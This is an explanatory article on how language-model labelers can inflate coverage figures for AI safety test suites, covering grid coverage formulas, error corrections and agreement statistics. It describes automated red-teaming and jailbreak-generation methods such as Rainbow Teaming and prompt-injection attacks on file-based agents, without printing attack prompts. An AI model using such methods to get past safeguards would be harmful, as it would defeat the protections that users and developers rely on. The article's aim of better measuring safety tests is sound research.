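# Construct validity of automatically labeled features in AI test suites

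## What does a coverage claim say when a model assigns the labels?

An AI test suite is a collection of inputs (prompts, scenarios or tasks) that developers give to an AI system to observe its behavior. In safety testing, language models now write many of these inputs, and a suite of several hundred takes little effort to produce. To show that a suite is varied as well as large, developers sort its inputs by abstract properties, such as the type of harm an input invites, the style of attack it uses or the pressure it puts on the system. A language model often does this sorting too. The developers then report how many of the possible combinations of these properties their inputs reach, and call this coverage.

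If a developer reports that "our suite covers 95 of 100 combinations of risk category and attack style", most readers will conclude that the system has faced nearly every kind of attack on the list. That conclusion depends on three conditions, and the coverage figure doesn't show whether any of them holds. The labels must be right, so that an input filed under "privacy" and "role play" really concerns privacy and uses role play. The axes must matter, because if the system fails for reasons unrelated to risk category or attack style, even a full grid gives little information about where it will fail next. The combinations must also be comparable, because the figure gives each one the same weight, whether it contains one feeble prompt or thirty strong ones, and whether users attempt it daily or never.

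### Counting cells

An axis is a property along which testers sort inputs, and a level is one of the values the axis can take. Risk category is an axis; "privacy" is one of its levels. A cell is one combination of levels, one from each axis, so two axes of ten levels each make 100 cells. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least a stated number of test inputs:

$$C_k = \frac{|\{b \in B : n(b) \ge k\}|}{|B|}$$

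Here *B* is the set of all cells, *n(b)* is the number of inputs in cell *b*, and *k* is the stated minimum. With *k* = 1, a single input fills a cell.

Testers can also count levels on one axis at a time, or count pairs of levels when the suite has more than two axes. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, set out both variants for simulated tests of self-driving software, where the axes include road conditions, type of interaction and degree of risk. For a single axis *d* with the set of levels *L<sub>d</sub>*, coverage is the share of levels that occur at least once:

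$$Cov_d = \frac{|\text{levels of } d \text{ that occur in the suite}|}{|L_d|}$$

Pairwise coverage applies the same fraction to combinations of levels from selected pairs of axes. The overall figure in WM-Cov is a weighted mix of the two:

$$Cov = \alpha \sum_d w_d\, Cov_d + (1-\alpha)\, Cov_{pair}$$

The weights *w<sub>d</sub>* add up to 1, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much single-axis coverage counts relative to pair coverage. The choice of α can change the score a lot. Ten inputs along the diagonal of a 10 by 10 grid include every level of both axes, so single-axis coverage is 100%, but they fill only 10% of the cells, so pair coverage is 10%. With α at one half, they score 55%.

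A current benchmark shows the same spread. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated attacks on AI agents that keep their instructions, memory and skills in files from one session to the next. They crossed nine risk categories with twelve attack strategies, and the benchmark's 330 cases cover 100 of the 108 pairings, or 93%. Every category and every strategy occurs, so coverage of each of these axes alone is 100%. The benchmark also has two other axes, the stage of the attack (planting a malicious instruction or triggering one already planted) and the kind of file involved (five kinds). Crossing all four axes makes 1,080 cells, but only 300 of the cases have a place on all four, so they can fill at most 28% of the cells. Coverage also depends on how many cases a cell needs. If a pairing needed four cases to count as covered, 330 cases could cover at most 82 of the 108. Each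 of these percentages would correctly describe the same benchmark, so readers can't interpret "93%" without knowing which axes the developers crossed and what minimum they set.

### Assigned and inferred labels

All of this arithmetic takes the labels as given. A label can be assigned or inferred. An assigned label comes from the instruction. A developer tells a generator to write a certain kind of prompt, and the prompt keeps that kind as its label. An inferred label comes from reading the finished input and deciding what kind it is. The model that sorts inputs into levels is called the labeler.

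The best-known case of assigned labels is a method for automated red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles and tries to find one effective attack prompt for each cell. Each round of the search starts from a prompt already in the grid and draws a target cell for a new prompt. In the paper's example, the starting prompt is labeled "criminal planning" and "role play", and the target cell is "fraud and scams" with "misspellings". A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style. If the result is too similar to the starting prompt, the program discards it. Otherwise, the system under test answers the new prompt, and another model compares that answer with the answer to the prompt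 currently in the target cell. The cell then holds whichever prompt drew the less safe answer.

No step checks whether the rewritten prompt belongs in the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues left this check out deliberately. Sampling the cell in advance let them avoid using a classifier, which, they wrote, "can be inaccurate". It also kept the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories and let the search favor cells where the existing prompts were weak. These are good reasons for a method meant to find attacks, but they leave the accuracy of the labels dependent on how well the rewriting model follows its instructions. Nobody measured that, whereas someone could have counted a classifier's errors.

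After 2,000 rounds the grids were full, with 100 prompts in 100 cells. If the program had drawn target cells evenly, the chance of never drawing a given cell would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. A full grid was therefore close to certain from the outset, whatever the prompts contained. A filled cell can guarantee little about its prompt, as one of the paper's experiments shows. The categories overlap, and when the researchers switched off the similarity filter, the search reused its most effective prompts across many cells. A standard measure of repeated wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79, while the grid stayed as full as before. The filter reduces this duplication, but it only tests whether a prompt differs from its parent, not whether it matches its label.

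There is some indirect evidence for the labels on one of the two axes, risk category. The researchers scored the answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer violated the prompt's assigned risk category. On 300 held-out prompts against one version of Llama 2, the success rate was 95%, which suggests that most of those prompts did lead to the kind of harm on their label. However, the categories overlap, so one answer could violate several. Attack style, the other axis, had no comparable check.

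Assigned labels are still in use two years later. AutoRedClaw gives its generator a running count of the cases for each combination and instructs it to favor combinations with few cases. A validation stage then checks that each case states an observable sign of success, that the agent will encounter the malicious content during its task, that the sign of success is not already present at the start, and that a trial agent can carry out the attack. A case could pass all four checks and still use a different strategy from the one on its label.

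*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses models to assign each prompt, after it is generated, to one of 154 cells in a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. A general-purpose language model classifies the attack style from the prompt alone. Llama Guard assigns the risk category from both the prompt and the tested system's response, so the same prompt can fall in different cells for different target models. When the researchers reran Rainbow Teaming under these rules, it covered 40% of the cells against a Llama model, 66% against a Gemma model and 46% against a Qwen model.

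The contrast with a full grid is large, but labeling accounts for an unknown part of it because the rerun also used more cells, other target models and different starting prompts. Inferred labels are also not enough on their own to establish coverage. Wang and colleagues' method reached 96% to 98% coverage by rewarding its generators whenever the labelers detected the requested category and style. Coverage measured by those same labelers therefore partly reflects how well the generators learned to produce the labels they were rewarded for.

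Cui and colleagues offer a way to keep the two kinds of label apart in the accounts. They call the conditions that the tester asked for *requested*, the conditions that occurred *realized*, and those backed by plausible, non-duplicate evidence *valid*. Two fractions follow, both taken over the requested cells:

$$C_{req \to real} = \frac{|\text{realized} \cap \text{requested}|}{|\text{requested}|} \qquad C_{valid} = \frac{|\text{valid} \cap \text{requested}|}{|\text{requested}|}$$

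If a tester asks a simulator for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets cars in daylight, the test suite still doesn't cover rainy nights. Inferred labels try to record what the simulator produced, because assigned labels record only what the tester requested.

In their main experiment, the team made 360 requests, 15 for each of 24 combinations of driving software, run length and scene description. The simulator and the driving software completed 304 of them. The 56 incomplete runs were unevenly distributed. One driving program completed all 90 of its short runs, while the other completed 58 of its 90 long runs and none in one of the 24 combinations. Coverage is therefore 24 out of 24 if we count requests, but at most 23 if we count completed runs. Completion is also a lenient standard, since the team did not present the experiment as a test of whether scenes matched their descriptions,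 such as whether a scene described as rainy dusk looked like one.

Moving from realized to valid evidence can change what a coverage figure means while barely changing its size. Cui and colleagues selected 100 events from a pool of 1,219 simulated traffic events in several ways. Selecting for coverage alone gave a coverage score of 0.243, but 58 of the 100 events were artifacts of the simulator, such as an emergency stop at a break in the map, and only 17 were genuine driving failures. Penalizing artifacts gave a score of 0.229, with 99 genuine failures and no artifacts. In an audit of 141 events, exact agreement on the validity label was only 41%, mainly because of disputes over which failures were duplicates, although the audit identified artifacts without error.

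### What construct validity means

Some axes need little justification because a program can measure them. When Samvelyan and colleagues applied their method to cybersecurity, one axis was prompt length in characters, divided into ten equal bins. The other was the type of cyberattack tactic, taken from a catalogue kept by the research organization MITRE. A label from that catalogue, such as "defense evasion", refers to a construct, an abstract property that nobody can observe directly, so a labeler has to judge from signs whether a prompt belongs under it.

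Psychologists met this problem when they tried to test for traits such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that construct validation is necessary whenever no available measure fully defines the quality being tested. Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires several kinds of further evidence, because the scores could instead reflect something else, such as academic ambition. The scores should rise with other signs of anxiety, such as friends' ratings of tenseness, and should be unrelated to things that would go with ambition, such as vocational aims.

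Validity therefore belongs to the conclusions people draw from a test. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service made this the center of his account in 1989. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he described validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. He used "score" for any coding of observed regularities, including those of situations and objects, and gave "situational stress" as an example. A label for the pressure in a test scenario fits that description. He also held, in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), that validity comes in degrees.

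Messick named two ways a measure can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, which would happen if a labeler recognized "authority manipulation" only when the writer poses as a police officer. It can also pick up something unrelated to the construct, which would happen if a labeler put every long and formal prompt under "technical terms". One labeler can have both faults, and the coverage figure would still look normal.

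Denny Borsboom and colleagues rejected this account of validity in 2004. They argued that validity is a property of the test, and that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, acknowledge that dissent but apply the interpretation-based view to AI evaluation. Their rule is that a wider gap between the measurement and the claim requires stronger evidence. For example, high scores on olympiad mathematics problems are fair evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

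The evidence a coverage claim needs depends on what it asserts. "The labeler placed at least one prompt in 95 of 100 cells" needs only the labeler's records. "The system has faced 95 kinds of attack" needs evidence that the labels capture those kinds. "Few kinds of failure remain undiscovered" also needs evidence that the axes track the causes of failure. A suite whose labels can't support the third claim may still support the first, which is a reason to state the claim precisely rather than discard the suite.

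Such evidence is often missing even for the benchmarks themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half relied on a contested definition of their central concept or gave none, and somewhat fewer than half reported neither an argument nor data to support their construct validity. The review covered what whole benchmarks measure and did not examine the labels on individual inputs.

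### Reliability is a separate property

Reliability is how consistently a labeler gives the same label to the same or equivalent inputs. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI evaluation that psychologists made, between construct validity, which concerns what a measurement captures, and inter-rater reliability, which concerns how consistently raters score.

A labeler that chooses "authority manipulation" whenever a prompt contains the word "doctor" is perfectly reliable, since it will return the same label on every run and a second labeler with the same rule will always agree with it. But it will also apply that label to a patient's innocent question about a doctor's appointment and miss a prompt whose writer pretends to be a judge. Consistency therefore does not establish that a label means what its name suggests. It is still worth having, because a labeler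 that gives one prompt three different styles on three runs can be right at most once if the styles are exclusive.

Wang and colleagues had another model, which had played no part in training or in the main evaluation, relabel the attack styles. Their method still scored higher than its rivals on a combined measure of harmfulness and variety, so the ranking does not depend on one labeler's quirks. The same caution applies to this check, because it does not test whether either model labels "emotional manipulation" as a careful human reader would, and two models with similar training could make the same mistake.

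### Labelers and judges

Much of the research on language models as measuring instruments concerns judges, which score the outputs of a system under test, rather than labelers, which classify the prompts. Rainbow Teaming shows how easily evidence about one can be mistaken for evidence about the other. On 100 pairs of prompts and responses, two humans agreed 83% of the time on whether a response was unsafe, humans and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time, and humans and Llama Guard 78%. Those figures support the paper's attack success rates, but they don't measure whether the prompts in the "slang" column use slang.

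Some findings about judges should also hold for labelers. The same models often do both jobs from written definitions in a prompt, and a model sensitive to the wording of a scoring instruction will probably be sensitive to the wording of a labeling instruction.

The tasks differ, however, in ways that limit the transfer. A safety judge commonly answers yes or no, whereas a labeler picks among ten or more levels that may overlap. Two raters guessing evenly at random agree half the time on a yes-or-no question and a tenth of the time on a ten-level axis, so 80% agreement is much further above chance on the ten-level axis. A judge's answer can also sometimes be checked against facts. If an attack aims to delete a file, a program can check whether the file is still there, which is how AutoRedClaw decides success. There is no comparable check for whether a prompt was manipulative. Finally, a judge's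 mistake changes the failure rate within a cell, while a labeler's mistake moves the input into another cell and can change which cells count as covered.

One model can both judge responses and label prompts. In Wang and colleagues' work, Llama Guard judges how unsafe a response is, and it also chooses the risk category that determines the prompt's position on the grid. Validating its safety ratings would not test its category labels, even though it produces both from a single reading of the same text.

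## How much can labeling errors distort a coverage figure?

When one input is enough for a cell to count as covered, scattered labeling errors raise the coverage figure. A cell with sixteen inputs stays covered if three of them are wrongly assigned to other cells, but an empty cell counts as covered if even one input is wrongly assigned to it. The increase can be large even if the labeler is right most of the time.

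### How 60% becomes 95%

Suppose a suite has 1,000 inputs on a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. The inputs actually fall in only 60 of the 100 cells, about 16.7 in each, and every row and column has four empty cells. The labeler gets each axis right 90% of the time, a round number assumed for illustration. Its errors on the two axes are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong labels on each axis, so each wrong label has a probability of 0.1/9, or about 0.011.

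A labeler can put an input in an empty cell of the same row by getting the row right but mistaking the input's column for that cell's column. If the input belongs in a different row and column, the labeler has to mistake both for those of the empty cell.

| True position of the input | Number of inputs | Chance that each lands in the empty cell | Expected strays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same row | 100 | 0.9 × 0.011 = 0.01 | 1.0 |
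| Same column | 100 | 0.9 × 0.011 = 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Elsewhere | 800 | 0.011 × 0.011 = 0.00012 | 0.1 |

The empty cell receives about 2.1 strays on average. The chance that it receives none is

$$0.99^{200} \times 0.99988^{800} \approx 0.12$$

so it looks occupied with probability 0.88. About 35 of the 40 empty cells will look occupied. The 60 occupied cells keep about 15 inputs each and almost never look empty, so the developers report 95% coverage when the truth is 60%.

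A much better labeler reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At 99% accuracy on each axis, an empty cell receives 0.22 strays on average and looks occupied 20% of the time, and reported coverage is 68%. The number of strays also grows with the number of inputs. With the original labeler and the same 60 cells, reported coverage would be about 74% at 200 inputs and almost 100% at 5,000. If developers keep generating the same kinds of prompt, reported coverage will therefore rise even though the prompts fill no new cells.

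Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate the share of sites a species occupies. In *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species*, a study of pikas (small mountain relatives of the rabbit), surveyors misidentified pika calls 4.3% of the time on average, and a model that ignored false detections estimated occupancy 9% higher than one that allowed for them. The false detections were most likely real pikas calling from outside the survey site, much like test items that belong in a neighboring cell. *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* describes the same risk of overestimation when software identifies the species.

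### Requiring five inputs per cell

The obvious defense is to raise the minimum. An empty cell in the example receives five or more strays only about 6% of the time, so with a minimum of five, two or three empty cells still count as covered and reported coverage falls back to about 62%.

The rule works well here because every occupied cell in the example has many inputs. Suppose instead that 20 of the 60 occupied cells hold only three inputs each and the other 40 hold 23.5 on average, arranged so that each row and column still has 100 inputs. After labeling, a three-input cell has about 2.4 of its own inputs and about 2.0 mislabeled ones from other cells, so it reaches five slightly less than half the time. About 11 of these 20 cells drop out, and reported coverage is about 52%. True coverage is 60% if a cell needs one input and 40% if it needs five, so 52% is wrong on either definition.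 The cells that drop out represent unusual combinations, which testers may most want to know about.

The minimum number of inputs needed to count a cell as covered also has to rise with the size of the suite. With 5,000 inputs, labeling errors place about ten inputs in a cell that should be empty, so a minimum of five would again give a reported coverage of about 99%.

### More axes, and errors with a pattern

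An input is in the right cell only if all its labels are correct. If errors are independent and accuracy is 90% on each axis, the share of inputs in the right cell is 0.9 to the power of the number of axes: 81% for two axes, 73% for three, 66% for four and 59% for five. To put 90% of inputs in the right cell of a four-axis grid, a labeler would need 97.4% accuracy on each axis.

Adding axes also creates many more empty cells that mislabeled inputs can appear to fill. Four axes of ten levels make 10,000 cells. If 1,000 inputs truly occupy 100 cells that lie far apart, with ten inputs in each, the labeler puts about 344 inputs in the wrong cell. Nearly all of these land in cells that would otherwise be empty, so the suite appears to reach about 430 cells, more than four times the true number.

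Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing prompt may mislead the labeler about both its risk category and its attack style. If errors on the two axes of the original grid always coincided, 90% of inputs would be in the right cell instead of 81%. Reported coverage would still be about 85%, because the misplaced inputs would scatter across the grid.

Labeling errors also tend to occur between similar levels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system in which a language model labels sampled content for policy violations. When experts reviewed items that the model had wrongly flagged, they typically found borderline material.

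Suppose the ten levels of each axis form five pairs of lookalikes, and the labeler only confuses levels within a pair. A cell can then exchange inputs with only three others. If the 40 empty cells form ten blocks of four lookalikes, no mislabeled inputs can reach them, and reported coverage is the correct 60%. If the empty cells are scattered among occupied lookalikes, each receives about three mislabeled inputs, and reported coverage is about 98%. The labeler is equally accurate in both cases, so a reader can't work out the error in the coverage figure from the labeler's accuracy alone.

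Systematic errors can also lower coverage. If a labeler marks every "slang" prompt as "misspellings", the whole slang column will appear empty, however many slang prompts the suite contains.

### Why rare levels suffer most

In the grid with thin cells, strays make up about 12% of the inputs in an average-sized cell but about 46% in a cell with three genuine inputs. Both cells receive about the same number of strays, but the thin one has fewer genuine inputs.

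For a single level, sensitivity is the share of members that the labeler recognizes, and specificity is the share of non-members that it correctly leaves out. The false positive rate is 1 minus specificity. When a level is rare, nearly all inputs are non-members, so even a tiny false positive rate can produce as many false positives as true ones. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, a violation accounts for 0.1% of views. If the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false alarms. Low sensitivity distorts the figure less, since missing a tenth of the violations lowers the measured share by only a tenth.

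Mislabeling also distorts any failure rate that testers compute within a level. In radiology, for example, hospitals can check a diagnostic model against labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 cases at several disease frequencies and scored diagnostic models against an imperfect labeler's output. If 1,000 patients have the disease and 9,000 don't, a labeler that catches every real case but has a specificity of 90% marks 1,900 patients as ill, 900 of them wrongly. A perfect diagnostic model flags only the 1,000 who are ill, so its measured sensitivity is 1,000 out of 1,900, or 53%. The paper's abstract gives the specificity for that figure as 95%, but its results section gives 90%, which matches the arithmetic. At 95%, the measured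 sensitivity would be 69%.

The main simulations assumed that the labeler and the diagnostic model make errors independently. Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated the best case, in which the two sets of errors overlap as much as possible. For a diagnostic model with true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, at the same disease frequency, the measured sensitivity was too low even in the best case once the labeler's specificity dropped below 95%.

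The medical newsletter AI-Rx makes a stronger claim, that a 2% labeling error can halve measured sensitivity, and credits it to the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* without naming the paper. That figure does not appear in the simulation by Chavoshi and colleagues, but the same arithmetic gives that result when a disease affects about 2% of patients. If the disease affected 1% of patients, as in the newsletter's example of a rare disease, measured sensitivity would fall to about a third.

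In a safety suite, the equivalent is a system that fails on every correctly labeled prompt in a thin cell and handles all the mislabeled ones. Its measured failure rate in that cell would be about 54%, so testers might mistake a complete failure for a partial one.

### Correcting an overall share

If testers know the two error rates, they can work back from the share of inputs that the labeler assigns to a level to the share that truly belongs there. Call the reported share *p*, the true share θ, sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*. The reported share consists of the genuine members that the labeler catches and the non-members that it lets in:

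$$p = Se\,\theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose a labeler puts 10% of inputs under "privacy", with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected share is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 inputs, roughly 67 concern privacy, and the labeler identifies 53 of them. It also puts 47 of the other 933 under "privacy", so nearly half of the 100 inputs with that label belong elsewhere.

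*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the reported share becomes ten points in the corrected one.

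The correction can also fail for rare levels, because the formula gives a negative answer when the reported share is smaller than the false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction for a model that classified pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. Because the model's specificity was 0.968, the researchers had to set the corrected share to zero whenever the reported share fell below 3.2%, so they couldn't tell a very small share from none. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge's specificity on one film catalog was estimated from three human-labeled examples, and three of the four corrected values were negative. If a labeler never reports a level, no correction can recover the true share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case, a batch of conversations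 in which an automated judge had reported no failures.

The correction also assumes that the error rates hold for the inputs being corrected. Rates measured on clear textbook examples will understate the errors in a suite full of ambiguous prompts. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate them on items sampled the same way as the content they measure. They normally publish the uncorrected share, but apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of that share, or when the model's bias grows large enough to be mistaken for a real trend.

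### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Another family of methods, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the two error rates. Humans label a small random sample of the suite, the labeler labels everything, and the difference between the two on the small sample corrects the total. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{human} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{rest} - \hat p_{sample})$$

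The first term is the share that humans find in their sample. The terms in brackets are the shares that the labeler finds in the rest of the suite and in that sample. The weight λ sets how much the model labels count, and testers choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Suppose humans find that 6% of 200 sampled inputs concern privacy, while the labeler reports 9% for those 200 and 10% for the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate is 6% + (10% − 9%) = 7%. With λ = 0, the estimate is the human figure of 6%, so a poor labeler need not distort the estimate much. However, humans must label a sample from each new suite. The error rates used in a Rogan-Gladen correction can be reused on another suite, but only if the labeler errs at the same rates on both.

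Sometimes testers need a decision rather than an estimate. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a test for certifying that a system's failure rate is below a limit when a model does most of the judging. Their work concerns judges of outputs, but the same arithmetic would apply to a labeler if a developer wanted to show that, for instance, at least 5% of a suite truly concerns privacy.

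The method first converts the limit into the rate that the judge would report. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable responses. A system exactly at the limit would have a reported failure rate of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30%. The test then subtracts a safety margin:

$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \alpha^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{n_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

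Here α is the limit, α′ is the converted limit and *f* is the judge's false positive rate. The judge scores *n<sub>J</sub>* responses, and the human-labeled set contains *n<sub>1</sub>* failures and *n<sub>0</sub>* acceptable responses. The factor 1.645 keeps the risk of certifying an unsafe system at about 5%. The last two terms under the square root account for the limited number of human labels.

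With 10,000 judged responses and 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, the cutoff for the reported failure rate is 25%. That corresponds to a true rate of about 19%, so a system with a true rate of 22% would usually miss certification despite being under the limit. If testers knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cutoff would correspond to a true rate of about 24%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "Oracle Gap". Certification using the 100 human labels alone would require an observed failure rate below about 18%, so the 10,000 model judgments add little in this case.

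In experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses, the method also beat human labels alone when the judge was good. Prediction-powered methods usually certified more of the deserving systems than this method did, but they give less information about the judge's errors. The 5% guarantee is approximate because the theorem allows an extra error that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when human-labeled samples are very small or failures are rare.

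### Which cells are empty?

These methods correct a total, which can be nearly right even when many individual labels are wrong. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled and moved the reported rate by only four percentage points. A coverage claim depends on which cell each input falls in, so errors in different cells don't cancel.

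Testers could apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to cells instead of inputs, with "looks occupied" as the test result. In the original example, every occupied cell looks occupied, so sensitivity is 1, but only 12% of empty cells look empty, so specificity is 0.12. On average, the formula corrects 95% back to 60%, but it divides by only 0.12, so each cell that gains or loses a stray changes the corrected figure by about eight points. Chance typically shifts the reported figure by two cells, or 17 points after correction. The correction is far steadier with a minimum of five, provided the suite has no thin cells.

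Correcting each cell's count separately doesn't identify the empty cells either. If testers know the labeler's exact error rates and each row and column has about 100 inputs, they can estimate a cell's true count as 1.27*n* − 2.66, where *n* is its labeled count. A cell with four labeled inputs then has an estimated true count of 2.4. But about six of the 40 truly empty cells will have four or more labeled inputs by chance, and testers can't use the counts to distinguish them from cells that have a few genuine inputs.

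Someone has to read the prompts to tell them apart. Pinterest does something similar when its measured share of violations jumps. The model relabels the same sample, and experts examine the flagged items that most influence the total before anyone accepts the change as real. This would take little work in the example grid, because the 40 empty cells contain only about 84 of the 1,000 inputs. Reading those inputs would expose the strays, but it would not find genuine prompts that the labeler had put in other cells. If a cell's only prompt had been put in a crowded neighboring cell, the first cell would look empty, and a reader would have to search the neighbor's inputs too to find the prompt.

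## How often do models and humans give a test input the same label?

When someone reads the prompts in a doubtful cell, testers have two sets of labels to compare, the reader's and the labeler's. The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of inputs that both raters put at the same level:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{inputs that both raters put at the same level}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Percent agreement is hard to interpret alone, because the agreement that raters would reach by guessing depends on how many labels there are and how often they use each one. The 83% agreement between humans in Rainbow Teaming would be well above chance if each person had called half of the responses unsafe. If each had called 90% of them unsafe, guessing at those rates would have produced 82% agreement, so 83% would be barely above chance.

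### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \qquad p_e = \sum_k h_k\, m_k$$

Here *h<sub>k</sub>* is the share of inputs that the human puts at level *k*, *m<sub>k</sub>* is the share that the model puts there, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if both labeled at random at those rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

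Suppose a human and a model each read 1,000 inputs and mark those with a rare property, such as an appeal to the writer's authority. Each marks 50 inputs, but they have only 25 in common.

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Human: no | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model and the human agree on 950 inputs, or 95%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47. Nearly all the agreement comes from the 925 inputs that neither rater marked. A model that never marked anything would also agree with the human 95% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

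Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It estimates chance disagreement from the pooled labels of all raters. In this example it is also 0.47. Alpha is useful when there are more than two raters or some labels are missing. It can also account for ordered levels, so that on an axis for pressure, confusing "mild" with "moderate" counts as less disagreement than confusing "mild" with "extreme".

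The statistician Kilem Gwet designed a third measure, AC1, for cases where one label is much more common than the others. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no label, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of inputs that the two raters mark "yes". In the example, this is 0.095, compared with 0.905 for kappa, so AC1 is 0.94. However, AC1 is slightly higher, at 0.95, for the model that never marks anything than for the model that finds half of the cases. A labeler can therefore have a high AC1 without being able to recognize a rare level at all.

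### When one label dominates

Gwet was responding to a weakness of kappa, which can fall just because a level is rare. Suppose a labeler assigns a level to 90% of the inputs that a human assigns to it, and to 5% of the others. If half of the inputs belong to the level, raw agreement is 92.5% and kappa is 0.85. If 2% belong, raw agreement rises to 94.9% and kappa drops to 0.40, although the labeler's error rates are unchanged. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these ranges are the same however common the level is.

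Whether the low value misleads depends on how testers use the labels. A value of 0.40 understates the labeler's general ability, which its sensitivity and specificity describe better. But it is a fair warning about coverage, because out of 1,000 inputs, the labeler would put 67 at the rare level, and the human would agree with only 18 of them.

Kappa carries no information about a judge when the human label never varies. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two responses. One of their benchmarks, RewardBench, puts the preferred response first by default, so the human label is always "first". Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and kappa is 0 for every judge, good or bad. After the researchers shuffled the order of the responses, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

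Kappa is also unstable in small samples when a level is rare. Suppose a human and a model each assign a rare level to 4 of 100 inputs and agree on 2 of them. Kappa is 0.48. If the model also assigns the level to one more of the human's four, kappa rises to 0.65. A confidence interval would show how imprecise these estimates are.

The full table of counts is the most useful thing to report, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from it. The next most useful is the agreement for each level. In the first example, the two raters' "yes" labels match 50% of the time (2 × 25 out of 50 + 50), and their "no" labels match 97% of the time. A single kappa for a ten-level axis averages over such differences, so a labeler could score well while failing completely on two levels. Readers also need to know how the testers chose the sample. A random sample of 300 inputs from a grid of 100 cells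 contains about three per cell, which is too few to check any one cell.

### A cyberattack taxonomy under audit

Direct evidence about labels on test inputs comes from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) had six small open models, with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, sort 125 harmful seed prompts by majority vote into 14 categories of cyberattack, including "other". They then combined each seed with 912 rewriting strategies to produce 114,000 finished prompts. Each finished prompt inherited its seed's category instead of being labeled separately.

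To measure agreement among the six models, the team used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They also had two experts label 300 prompts, half of them with five or six matching votes from the models and half with only three. The results for seven of the categories show how differently the measures can behave:

| Category | Kappa among the six models | Experts agreed with each other | Models' label matched, where experts agreed |
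|---|---|---|---|
| Keylogging (recording keystrokes) | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining extra access rights) | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 0.37 | 55.6% | 88.0% |
| Social engineering (manipulating people) | 0.60 | 29.5% | 38.5% |
| Remote code execution | 0.65 | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| Exploit kit delivery | 0.48 | 86.7% | 35.9% |
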